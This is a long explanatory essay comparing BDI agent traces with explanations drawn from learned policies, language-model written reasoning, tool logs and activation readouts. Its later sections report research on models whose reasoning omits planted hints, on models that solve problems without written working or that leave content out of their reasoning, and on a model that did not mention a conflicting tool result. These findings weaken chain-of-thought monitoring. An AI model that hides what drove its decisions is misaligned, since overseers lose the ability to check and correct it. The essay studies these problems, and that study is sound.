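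Kaptein had expected explanations to motivate the children, and suggests that they may not have read the longer messages and so picked activities more randomly. But random choice doesn't easily explain a fall to 9%, unless many children closed the list without choosing, because a child picking at random from four activities would choose the suggested one 25% of the time. The children also showed little interest in asking for explanations themselves, and only three requested both types during the trial.

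An activity often served several learning goals, and the app picked one at random to cite. The explanation therefore gave a real benefit of the activity, but not necessarily the reason the app suggested it, and the children had no way to notice the difference. Davidson draws this distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

The same is true of the other studies. Someone who reads "I did this because I do not have a mixer" would presumably rate it the same whether or not the program had checked for a mixer, so none of these ratings test whether an explanation is faithful.

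### Telling an error from a correction

When an explanation lowers trust, people may be wrongly distrusting a good agent or correcting too much trust in a poor one. Winikoff regards the systems in his study as trustworthy, which would make the drop an error. But participants saw each system act only three times and did not know how often it was right overall.

In the charging scenario, even the single action is debatable. The drone has agreed to guide a responder, then leaves to charge its battery. Its full explanation includes that it has received no new requests, so a participant might reasonably wonder whether it had forgotten the responder.

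An experiment can distinguish an error from a correction only if its agents are sometimes wrong. Suppose the domestic robot proposes to order beer and participants decide whether to approve the order. They can see the fridge but have not been told what makes the robot place an order. The order is correct in half the cases, because the fridge is empty, and mistaken in the other half, because the robot's camera has missed a bottle. Some participants get no explanation, and the others get one of two types. The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look.

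| Explanation | Correct orders approved | Mistaken orders approved | All orders approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Type A | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Type B | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Both types of explanation reduce approval of the robot's orders by the same amount overall. Type A does so by helping people catch mistakes. When the robot explains that it believed there was no beer, a participant who can see a bottle knows the order is wrong. Type B makes people more suspicious of every order, so they reject good ones too.

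The published studies have no data comparable to the column for mistaken orders. If Winikoff had tested an explanation like type A only on agents that acted correctly, it would have looked no better than giving no explanation. Explanations could therefore still be very useful when an agent goes wrong, even though he found that they did not raise trust.

The same experiment could test understanding by asking participants what the robot would do if there were one beer left. With a BDI agent, the experimenter can find the right answer by changing the belief and running the program again.

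It could also show whether faithfulness matters to users. Another group would hear that the robot was ordering beer because guests were coming. They might find this just as convincing and approve just as many correct orders. But the answer gives them no reason to look at the fridge, so they should approve more mistaken orders than people who heard the robot's actual reason.

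## Beliefs and goals ascribed to learned policies

When the domestic robot orders beer, a developer can look up the belief that led to the order, change it and run the program again. Suppose a company replaces the robot's seven plans with a learned policy, a mapping from situations to actions that the robot learns by trial and error. The policy might consist of a few million numbers, none of them labelled "beer" or "fridge". The new robot may still go to the fridge when its owner asks for a beer, and the owner may still say that it wants to fetch one. The owner has *ascribed* this goal to the robot by watching it and naming a goal that makes sense of what it does, not by reading the goal from the robot's data.

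A developer can check a reading against the stored data. Philosophers disagree about what would make an ascription true.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that successful prediction is enough. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* has four steps:

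1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett's intentional strategy, which predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, works well for a chess computer. We can predict that the computer won't take a knight because it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" has beliefs in the fullest sense. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he writes that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards".

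Dennett contrasts this with the view that believing there is milk in the fridge is a particular state of the brain, which scientists could in principle find. Something like that view is literally correct for a BDI agent, since a developer can find the statement about the fridge. Dennett's test doesn't require an identifiable internal state, so the trained robot could pass it too.

The main objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour yet process information differently, and that this difference affects whether their behaviour is intelligent. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic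 behaviour rather than its internal processes.

The same point applies on a smaller scale to the two coffee agents, one of which compares its options while the other looks up its choices in a table. The statement "Jo prefers the shop" predicts the behavior of both equally well. That is enough for someone who wants to know what an agent will do next, but not for someone who has to repair it.

### Building a policy graph

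People readily credit a machine with goals after watching a few episodes. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, proposed a way to test such guesses over many episodes, without access to the agent's internals:

1. *Observe.* Record what the trained agent does.
2. *Describe.* Translate each situation into a few statements, such as "at the fridge" and "one beer left". Situations with the same description count as one state.
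3. *Count.* For each state s, count how often the agent took each action a and which state s′ came next. This gives the probability P(s′, a | s). Also count how often the agent was in each state, which gives P(s).
4. *Define desires.* The analyst writes each desire d as a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, to perform there.
5. *Score.* For each state, compute the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire.

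The score for a state s is:

```
I_d(s) = sum, over every path p from s to a state in S_d,
         of P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)
```

P(p), the probability of the path, is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The sum leaves out paths on which the agent has fulfilled the desire along the way. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the result an intention, but "intention score" is a clearer name because the result is a probability, not a plan the agent has committed to.

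Suppose the trained robot is in the hall, and the analyst's desire is to take a beer when at the fridge. The robot always goes to the fridge. With probability 0.8 it finds several beers (state A), and with probability 0.2 it finds only one (state B). It takes a beer with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and then the episode ends. Its score in the hall is:

```
0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74
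```

To answer "why did you do that?", the method checks whether the action raises the score on average, by subtracting the current state's score from the average score of the states the action leads to. If the result is not positive, the method treats the action as a gamble and reports how likely it was to raise the score.

Going to the fridge leads to an average score of 0.74, which is the score the robot already had, so the rise is zero. The best available explanation is that the robot had a 0.8 chance of reaching a state with a score of 0.9. If the robot gave up in the hall half the time, its score there would fall to 0.37, and going to the fridge would raise it by 0.37. Oddly, the robot that sometimes gives up gets the stronger explanation. This happens because the method compares an action with the agent's own average behaviour in that state, so an action the agent always takes there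 produces no rise.

### What the threshold does

A score of 0.1 is weak evidence that the robot wants a beer, so the analyst sets a *commitment threshold* and ascribes the desire only in states whose score reaches it. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) describes the threshold as the scepticism of the person who receives the explanation.

Two measures show its effect: the share of time the agent spends in states with an ascribed desire, and reliability, which is the average score in those states. In the beer example, the robot spends 50% of its time in the hall, 40% in A and 10% in B.

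| Threshold | States where the analyst ascribes the desire | Share of time explained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hall, A, B | 100% | 74% |
| 0.5 | Hall, A | 90% | 81% |
| 0.8 | A | 40% | 90% |

A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Reliability and the share of time explained roughly match Dennett's terms "reliably" and "voluminously". But the reliability figure comes from the graph's own probabilities, so it does not test prediction on new episodes.

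### Cooks in a video game

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. They observed 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and defined three kinds of desire: to start a pot, to add onions to it and to serve the soup. They set the threshold at 0.5.

The best result came from a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks. The analyst could ascribe a desire to the trained cook on the side with the pots 77% of the time, with 91% reliability. Its partner could not reach the pots or the serving area, so none of the three desires ever applied to it, although it helped by passing things over the counter. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, the desires applied to the cooks that specialised in serving only about 15% of the time.

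A cook that acted at random also got a high reliability figure. It has no goals, but it sometimes reaches a state by chance where a few random actions are likely to fulfil a desire. In the cramped kitchen, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states. Judged by reliability alone, a random agent would therefore appear to have intentions, and only the small share of time it spends in these states shows that it does not.

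The scores also depend on a cutoff. The formula has no time limit, and a cook that keeps serving soup will eventually serve another from almost any state, so the full sum would be close to 1 nearly everywhere. In practice, the program works backwards from the desired states and drops any contribution below the cutoff, usually 0.0001. For example, it would drop a particular sequence of six random actions, each chosen from six options, because the sequence has a probability of about 0.00002. The score is therefore higher for results that the agent reaches soon and by a predictable route.

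Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested the state descriptions by building substitute cooks that choose their actions from the graph's probabilities. In the divided kitchen, one trained cook and its partner scored 108 points on average. When a substitute replaced that cook, the pair scored nothing if the descriptions omitted the partner's position, but did as well as the original pair if they included it. The intention measures hardly differed between the descriptions, so good results on them do not show that the graph has captured what the agent responds to.

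The method revealed useful things about the cooks. For example, one cook stood at a finished pot holding a dish, but its score for serving was only 0.505. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues examined the graph and found that the partner was near the dishes and might be about to take one, in which case the first cook often left the serving to the partner.

### Drivers and stop signs

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. People drove the cars that collected this data, but the method still applies because it uses only observed behaviour. The researchers described each situation with eleven features, such as speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead, and defined both safe and unsafe desires.

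| Desire | Share of time ascribed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Most of the behaviour was ordinary lane keeping, which accounts for much of the high overall figure. The desire "ignore a stop sign" means being in motion near a stop sign and doing anything other than braking or stopping. This definition covers both a driver who saw the sign and drove on and one who never saw it. The two cases would differ in a BDI trace, because only the driver who saw the sign would have a belief about it.

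At night, the method never ascribed a desire to approach a stop sign or to ignore one. These two desires cover everything a moving car can do near a stop sign, so the most likely explanation is that the night scenes contained no recorded stop signs, which is one possibility Montese and colleagues suggest. In that case, the result reflects a gap in the data rather than how the cars drove.

An analyst's list of desires can leave out the one that explains an action. In one scene, another car cuts in and the driver brakes. When Montese and colleagues queried the system, its explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising the score by 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a collision, but that desire was not on the list. Montese and colleagues treat the tiny rise as a sign that a desire is missing and plan to add more. In the same scene, a gap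 in the map made the ascribed lane change start later than the real one.

### Agents that pursue several intentions

The same scene is the main example in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a short account of doctoral work in progress. The car intends to change lanes and stay safe. It can do both until the other car cuts in, and then it brakes. A good explanation would be that the car put safety ahead of the lane change. Montese argues that existing methods cannot explain such a choice because they assume a single goal or pick out the most probable goals.

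Montese also points out that the intention score depends on both whether the agent chooses actions that lead to the result and whether the world allows it. To separate these, Montese proposes computing a second number, the *potential intention*, the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. In front of the last beer, the trained robot has a score of 0.1 and a potential of 1, so it could take the beer but usually doesn't. If it always tried to take the beer but the fridge door opened only one time in ten, both numbers would be 0.1.

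Montese plans to use this to infer an agent's priorities and then map which of its intentions help, hinder or do not affect one another. Inferring priorities from choices will still have the same problem as with the coffee agents, because an agent may act as if it ranked its options without ranking them.

### Comparison with a BDI trace

| | BDI trace | Policy graph |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the vocabulary | The programmer, and the interpreter uses it to choose | The analyst, and the policy may use nothing like it |
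| Unseen situations | The plans' conditions still apply | The graph has no data |
| What "why" means | This condition led to the choice | This action tends to make that result more likely |

A programmer can give a belief or goal a misleading name, but the interpreter still checks the condition behind it. A learned policy does not use the analyst's terms in this way, so an explanation from a policy graph is not faithful in the sense that applies to programs, even when its predictions are excellent. But the analyst can choose words that the audience already understands, and the method also works for agents whose makers will not reveal how the agents work.

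Late in one run of the soup game, a cook holding soup in front of a counter with an onion on it kept turning back and forth and interacting with the onion. This state had never come up during the 1,500 episodes, so the graph contained nothing about it, just when an explanation would have been most useful. "Why not" questions are also hard to answer, because the graph has little or no data on actions that the agent rarely takes. By contrast, a developer can evaluate a BDI agent's context conditions for any set of beliefs, including sets that have never occurred.

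Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that observational statistics cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They suggest that a program with access to the environment could try the missing actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) goes further by defining intention in causal terms, then uses the definition to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour.

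Experiments can therefore show what causes some tendencies. A developer could test the trained robot a hundred times with one beer in the fridge and a hundred times with two. If the robot took a beer only when there were two, the number of beers would have caused the difference. The developer still would not know whether the robot was saving the last beer for someone or had simply received less reward in training whenever it emptied the fridge.

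## Language models' written reasoning compared with a BDI trace

If a language model controlled the robot, the owner could ask the robot why it had left the last beer in the fridge, and it would answer in words. It might also have written out its reasons before acting. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Many recent models produce *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action, because working through a hard problem in text helps them solve it.

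Suppose the owner asks for a beer when the fridge is empty, and the model writes:

> The owner wants a beer. The fridge is empty, so I can't bring one. I should order more. Five is a sensible number for a household.

The robot then orders five beers. Its written reasoning closely resembles the BDI robot's trace for cycle 8, since both contain a goal, a fact about the fridge and an action. The written reasoning also includes a reason for ordering five, which the BDI trace could not provide. Most owners would probably prefer this explanation, but whether it is faithful depends on how the model produced the text.

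### How the two records come about

A BDI interpreter records a step because it has just executed that step. The code that writes the trace is separate from the agent's plans, so the trace would have the same form even if the plans were poor or the beliefs were false.

A language model writes by reading the text so far, computing a probability for every possible next token, adding one of them to the text and repeating. It writes its reasoning this way, and then the answer or the instruction to order beer. No separate component records its computation, and the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, called *activations*, do not appear in the text.

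The text still matters because the network reads it when producing the answer. Once the network has written that the fridge is empty, that sentence is an input to the choice, much as a stored belief is in a BDI agent. In a long calculation, the text also holds intermediate results. Written reasoning therefore partly resembles the log in event sourcing, except that a language model can also act on things it never writes down. For example, if the robot's instructions include an old shopping list with "5 beers" on it, the number may have come from that list, and the remark about a sensible number for a household may have had no effect on the choice.

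*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that if developers reward a model for the content of its reasoning, the reasoning may reflect even less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding only the final answers for looking good could have a similar effect, because the same parts of the network help to produce the answers and the reasoning. It adds that supervising the reasoning might also make models reason in safer ways, and calls for more research on the trade-off. A BDI interpreter doesn't have this problem, because nobody trains it to write traces that people like.

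### Planting a hint

A developer cannot look up a language model's beliefs in a list, but can change what it reads. In the first main test of faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. A developer could test the robot in a similar way by changing the shopping list from five beers to eight. If the robot ordered eight and wrote that eight was a sensible number, its reasoning would have left out the shopping list, which determined the number.

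In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the test with six kinds of hint, including a remark that the user favoured a certain answer and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These rates describe models released in early 2025.

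Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out (2,064 tokens) than when it mentioned it (1,439), so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for correct answers. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger test on 12 open-weight models. It compares the written reasoning with the visible answer, which is often all that a user reads. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The second figure is the remainder after subtracting the others.

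| Where the model's text acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Written reasoning and visible answer | 32.3% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Readers of the answers alone would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases. The written reasoning acknowledged it in almost 88%, a far higher rate than Chen and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and may have counted different things as acknowledgement, so the higher rate doesn't show that models have become more faithful. The rates also varied widely across models and types of hint.

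More fundamentally, the test detects only the influences that researchers think to plant. The developer of the domestic robot can list every belief in the program and vary each one. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a model that mentioned every planted hint could still leave out another influence on its answer. Copying a hinted answer also takes no working out, so the model has little need to write about the hint. Its reasoning might leave out less when the answer depends on a long calculation.

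### Cutting and editing the reasoning

The second main test changes the reasoning but keeps the question the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. In other runs, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, it may have been determined before the model wrote the reasoning, in which case the reasoning had no effect on it.

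The results depended on the task. On a set of algebra problems, the model gave a different answer with reasoning than without it in more than 60% of cases. On three of the other seven tasks, the figure was under 10%. The models were older ones, but this variation is a good reason not to call a model's reasoning faithful or unfaithful in general.

Backup causes make an unchanged answer hard to interpret. A model may reach an answer through its written steps but also be able to reach it without them, just as Jo could have got coffee without money. Cutting the steps then leaves the answer the same, even though they produced it in the original run. A developer can't rule this out by disabling a backup plan, as with the coffee agent, because a language model has no such plan to disable.

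If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the text affected the answer, but it may still leave out other influences. For example, the robot might order a different number if a developer deleted the sentence about a sensible number, even if the shopping list first suggested the original number.

Neither test measures readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the reasoning (*legibility*) and whether the text contains all the steps the model needed for its answer (*coverage*). The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness. Steps that are easy to follow and lead to the right answer explain well why the answer is right, but they may not explain why the model gave it.

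Imperfect reasoning can still be informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that people or programs checking a model for misbehaviour did better with its written reasoning than with its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually more useful. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies here, since usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. But a developer looking for the cause of a strange order would want to read the robot's reasoning first, and could then test whatever it suggests.

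### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that works much like a planted hint, in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all of them denied that it could have affected their choice.

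Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people are asked for a reason, they give one that seems a likely cause. This would explain why people are often right about themselves, since the likely cause is often the real one. It would also explain why outsiders who only read a description of the situation tend to give the same reasons as the participants.

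Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that this went too far, and that psychologists should ask when people have access to their mental processes, not whether they do. They also objected to the design of many of the experiments. Each participant saw only one version of a situation, while the experimenters detected the influence by comparing groups who saw different versions, so participants could hardly report a difference that was visible only in the comparison. The objection partly applies to language models. A model given a hint has no access to the answer it would have given without one, but the hint is in its input, so its reasoning could at least mention it.

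Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud during a task can report accurately what they are attending to, whereas people who explain themselves afterwards often fill in what they don't remember. A model's written reasoning is more like thinking aloud, and its reply to a later "why did you do that?" is more like the shoppers' answers. If the comparison holds, the written reasoning should be better evidence than the later reply. But a person who thinks aloud puts into words something already in mind, and researchers have not established that a model does the same when it writes.

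A comparison with people is a weak defence of language models' explanations, because people's reports are a low standard and a BDI trace meets a higher one.

### Harder problems with less writing

Tests of written reasoning require a model to write its reasoning down, and by late 2026 models could do much more without doing so. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models before release. They conclude that many of the properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

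One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. Both times are estimates.

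A language model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning leaves no steps to check. A student would normally have a page of working, in which a teacher could find the step that went wrong. If the model gets a problem wrong and someone asks why, it can only produce an explanation afterwards. A BDI interpreter's trace still has an entry for each plan the agent selects, even as the agent's plans improve.

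AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this more successfully than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, it means that a factor's absence from the written reasoning is now weaker evidence that it played no part in the decision.

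In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes of the change and found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that network design, training methods and the wish to save computing time also contribute. A small model that writes a lot can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and its work is easier to check, but the extra text takes time and costs money.

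Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes how OpenAI altered its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may also mean that each written step stands for more unwritten computation, so the same amount of text explains less.

Written reasoning remains valuable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. But explaining a language model's actions also requires a second source of evidence. The two candidates are the record of what the model did with its tools and the activations inside the network.

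### Building an explanation from tool calls

Many language models now work as agents that use tools, such as a web search or a program for running code. The software around the model logs each tool call and its result. This log is like a BDI trace in that it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

These logs can be extremely long. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, proposed a way to turn them into reports that a user can read:

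1. *Split the task.* A language model breaks the user's request into separate requirements, each of which someone could check independently.
2. *Find the commitments.* At each step, it judges from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating a requirement as settled.
3. *Find the evidence.* It looks for earlier entries that support the requirement. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own text, and external evidence comes from what the tools returned.
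4. *Check the references.* Ordinary code rejects any commitment or piece of evidence that does not point to a suitable entry in the log.
5. *Compare.* Fixed rules give each requirement a label according to whether the agent's behaviour matches the evidence.
6. *Write the explanation.* A language model puts the finished report into plain English, and its instructions forbid it to add anything.

Suppose the owner asks an agent to order beer from the cheapest shop that delivers tonight. The log shows that the agent looked up the prices at two shops, found that shop B was cheaper, and ordered there. The method would describe the moment before the order like this:

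| Requirement | Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop B is the cheapest | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Shop B delivers tonight | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |

The owner learns that the agent never checked the delivery time, which is useful if the beer doesn't arrive. Other labels cover the opposite mistake, where the log contains the evidence but the agent acts as if the question were unresolved.

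The labels can overstate the evidence for the agent's decision. If the agent had written "shop B delivers tonight" in its notes before ordering, the second requirement would count as "self grounded", which the method treats as agreement between behaviour and evidence. But the only evidence would be the agent's own statement, which might be a guess. A reader therefore needs to check which type of evidence the label refers to.

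Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 logs from agents that answered difficult questions with tools such as web search, a PDF reader and a calculator. For 32 of these logs, a person independently filled in the same kind of report. The method's reports matched 82% of the person's entries in every detail. When the same language model filled in the whole report in a single step, its reports matched 6%.

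Accuracy was 90% and 84% for two agents that made explicit tool calls, and 64% for a third whose logs contained mostly its own reasoning. This may be because actions are easier to identify than thoughts, but the third agent had only eight logs, so the difference could have other causes.

The language model also wrote simple summaries, for which it just read the log and explained it. In the human evaluation, 46% of these were rejected as unfaithful to the log and only 31% got a good overall rating, compared with 97% for the full method. For the 23 summaries that a second language model also rated, the human rating was favourable for 22% and the model's for 83%. A language model can evidently give a favourable rating to a fluent but untrue account of what an agent did. All the explanations came from one lightweight model, though, and a stronger one might have summarised the logs better without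 help.

### What a tool log proves

The log is strong evidence of what the agent did. If it contains an order to shop B after two price lookups, the agent placed that order at that point and had those prices. The log can also rule out some reasons. No tool reported that shop B delivers tonight, so such a report cannot be why the agent chose it.

The log doesn't show which of the available facts the agent acted on. The price of B's beer was a reason to order there, but the agent might have picked B because it came first in the search results, or because B's name was common in the agent's training text. Davidson distinguishes between having a reason and acting on it, and the log shows only that the agent had a reason. A BDI trace also records which plans were applicable.

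A developer can narrow the gap by swapping the two prices in the tool's reply and running the agent again several times. A consistent switch to shop A would show that price made a difference. One run of each version would not be enough, because a language model may choose differently on identical runs. Vineis and colleagues did not test for causes in this way. They state that their method explains only the behaviour and evidence in the log, and they do not offer it as a check on whether the agent's answer was correct.

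Step 2 also involves some interpretation. The agent has no stored commitment about delivery times, so a language model infers one from the next action, much as the analyst of a policy graph ascribes a desire to an agent trained to cook. Readers can check this inference against the log entry it cites, which they can't do for most ascriptions.

### Translating internal activity into text

A model's activations contain information that its written reasoning may leave out, but they are long lists of numbers, so researchers have built several tools to translate them. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using activations that researchers have paired with questions and answers. Such tools depend on examples where people already have a good idea of what the activations represent.

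Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this. They use two further copies of the model. The first reads an activation and describes it in words. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If h is the original activation, h′ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, their measure of success is:

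```
share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Training rewards both copies for keeping the error small, but the formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the training with ordinary summaries of text, which helps keep the descriptions in normal English.

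One of their cases shows what such a readout can add to a tool log. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The log shows that the tool's result and the answer differed, but not why. The readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then used its own result. A second technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this by showing that both numbers influenced the final answer, the earlier one more strongly.

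The readouts also mentioned deception, but only where the model wrote 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model was registering the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Their reading is plausible, but this case shows that a readout can still need a lot of interpretation.

In a test similar to the planted hint, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number but told it in a line of its instructions that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the readouts. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readouts and used the second copy to work out the matching change in the activations. When they applied that change inside the network, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Of all the tests on language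 models, this comes closest to changing a BDI agent's belief and running the selection again.

This test is much less precise than changing `available(beer,fridge)` in a BDI agent, which alters one belief and nothing else. In a similar experiment, the researchers edited a readout to make the model end a couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

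Readouts can also help researchers find causes outside the run. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the model replied, the readouts kept referring to the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A BDI trace has no equivalent, because it doesn't record where the plans came from.

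### How far to trust a readout

The readouts often contain false statements. One readout for a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to show whether an individual claim was true.

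These checks all test claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. An explanation depends on claims about what the model was computing, and there is no text to check those against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, warns that the readouts could be wrong about the model's reasoning in the same way. The company's researchers look for themes and try to confirm a finding by other methods before they fully trust it. The tool was also expensive to run in May 2026 because it had to generate hundreds of tokens for each activation.

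Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to base some of its production monitors on such tools. His team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Similarly, an owner who wanted to know why the robot ordered five beers should treat a readout as a good reason to test whether changing the shopping list changes the order, but as weak evidence that the list was the cause.

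### Four records compared

BDI agents produce better records because somebody wrote their plans, but many tasks have no such plans. The agents in Vineis and colleagues' tests searched the web, read documents and wrote code to answer questions that no programmer had prepared them for. Writing plans for such questions in advance would be close to hopeless, since the next step often depends on what a page contains. A developer who needs these abilities has to use the last three records in the table, unless the language model can work inside a BDI agent.

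| Record | What it contains | How to check it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI trace | Belief changes, applicable plans, choices and actions, which the interpreter records as it executes them | Rebuild the beliefs, change one and run the selection again | Often omits why the agent preferred one applicable plan to another; cannot show why the programmer wrote a plan or what lay behind a percept |
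| Written reasoning | Text that the network produces before its answer | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it; cut or edit the text and see whether the answer changes | May omit what drove the answer, and may be missing altogether even for hard problems |
| Tool log | Calls to tools, with their inputs and results | Compare each claim with the entries; change a tool's result and run the agent again | Shows which information the agent had, but not which it acted on |
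| Internal readout | A description in words of the network's activations at one point | Rebuild the activations from the description; edit it and see whether the behaviour changes; compare with a second technique | Invents details, and its claims about the model's reasoning are hard to confirm |

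## Agents that combine programmed plans with learned parts

Many researchers add learned parts, such as language models, to BDI agents so that the agents can handle situations their programmers did not plan for. How much of a decision people can still explain from the trace depends on which step of the decision a learned part takes over.

Agiollo and Omicini sorted 98 systems that combine BDI reasoning with learning by the reasoning step in which learning is used. In 81 of them, learning helps to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. Fifty use language models. The total of 98 is generous because it includes agents whose designers never mention BDI, such as language models that keep their knowledge in a text memory. In some systems, the beliefs exist only in a neural network's parameters, so a developer has no list of beliefs to look up.

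Four uses of learning matter most for explanation:

| Learned part | What the recorded steps still show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which belief arrived, when, and which plan it made usable | Why the sensor data produced that belief |
| Plan selection | Which plans were applicable and which one the agent took | Why the learned selector favoured that plan |
| Plan writing | Which plan ran and which of its conditions held | Why the language model wrote the plan that way |
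| Wording | The whole decision | Whether the sentences match it |

### A belief from an image classifier

In Dennis and Oren's dialogue about the Mars rover, the questions ended when the rover cited a percept of unsafe terrain. Suppose this percept came from an image classifier, a network trained on labelled pictures. The classifier gives each camera image a score between 0 and 1 for "unsafe". If the score is 0.5 or higher, the software adds the belief that the terrain is unsafe, which triggers a plan to stop.

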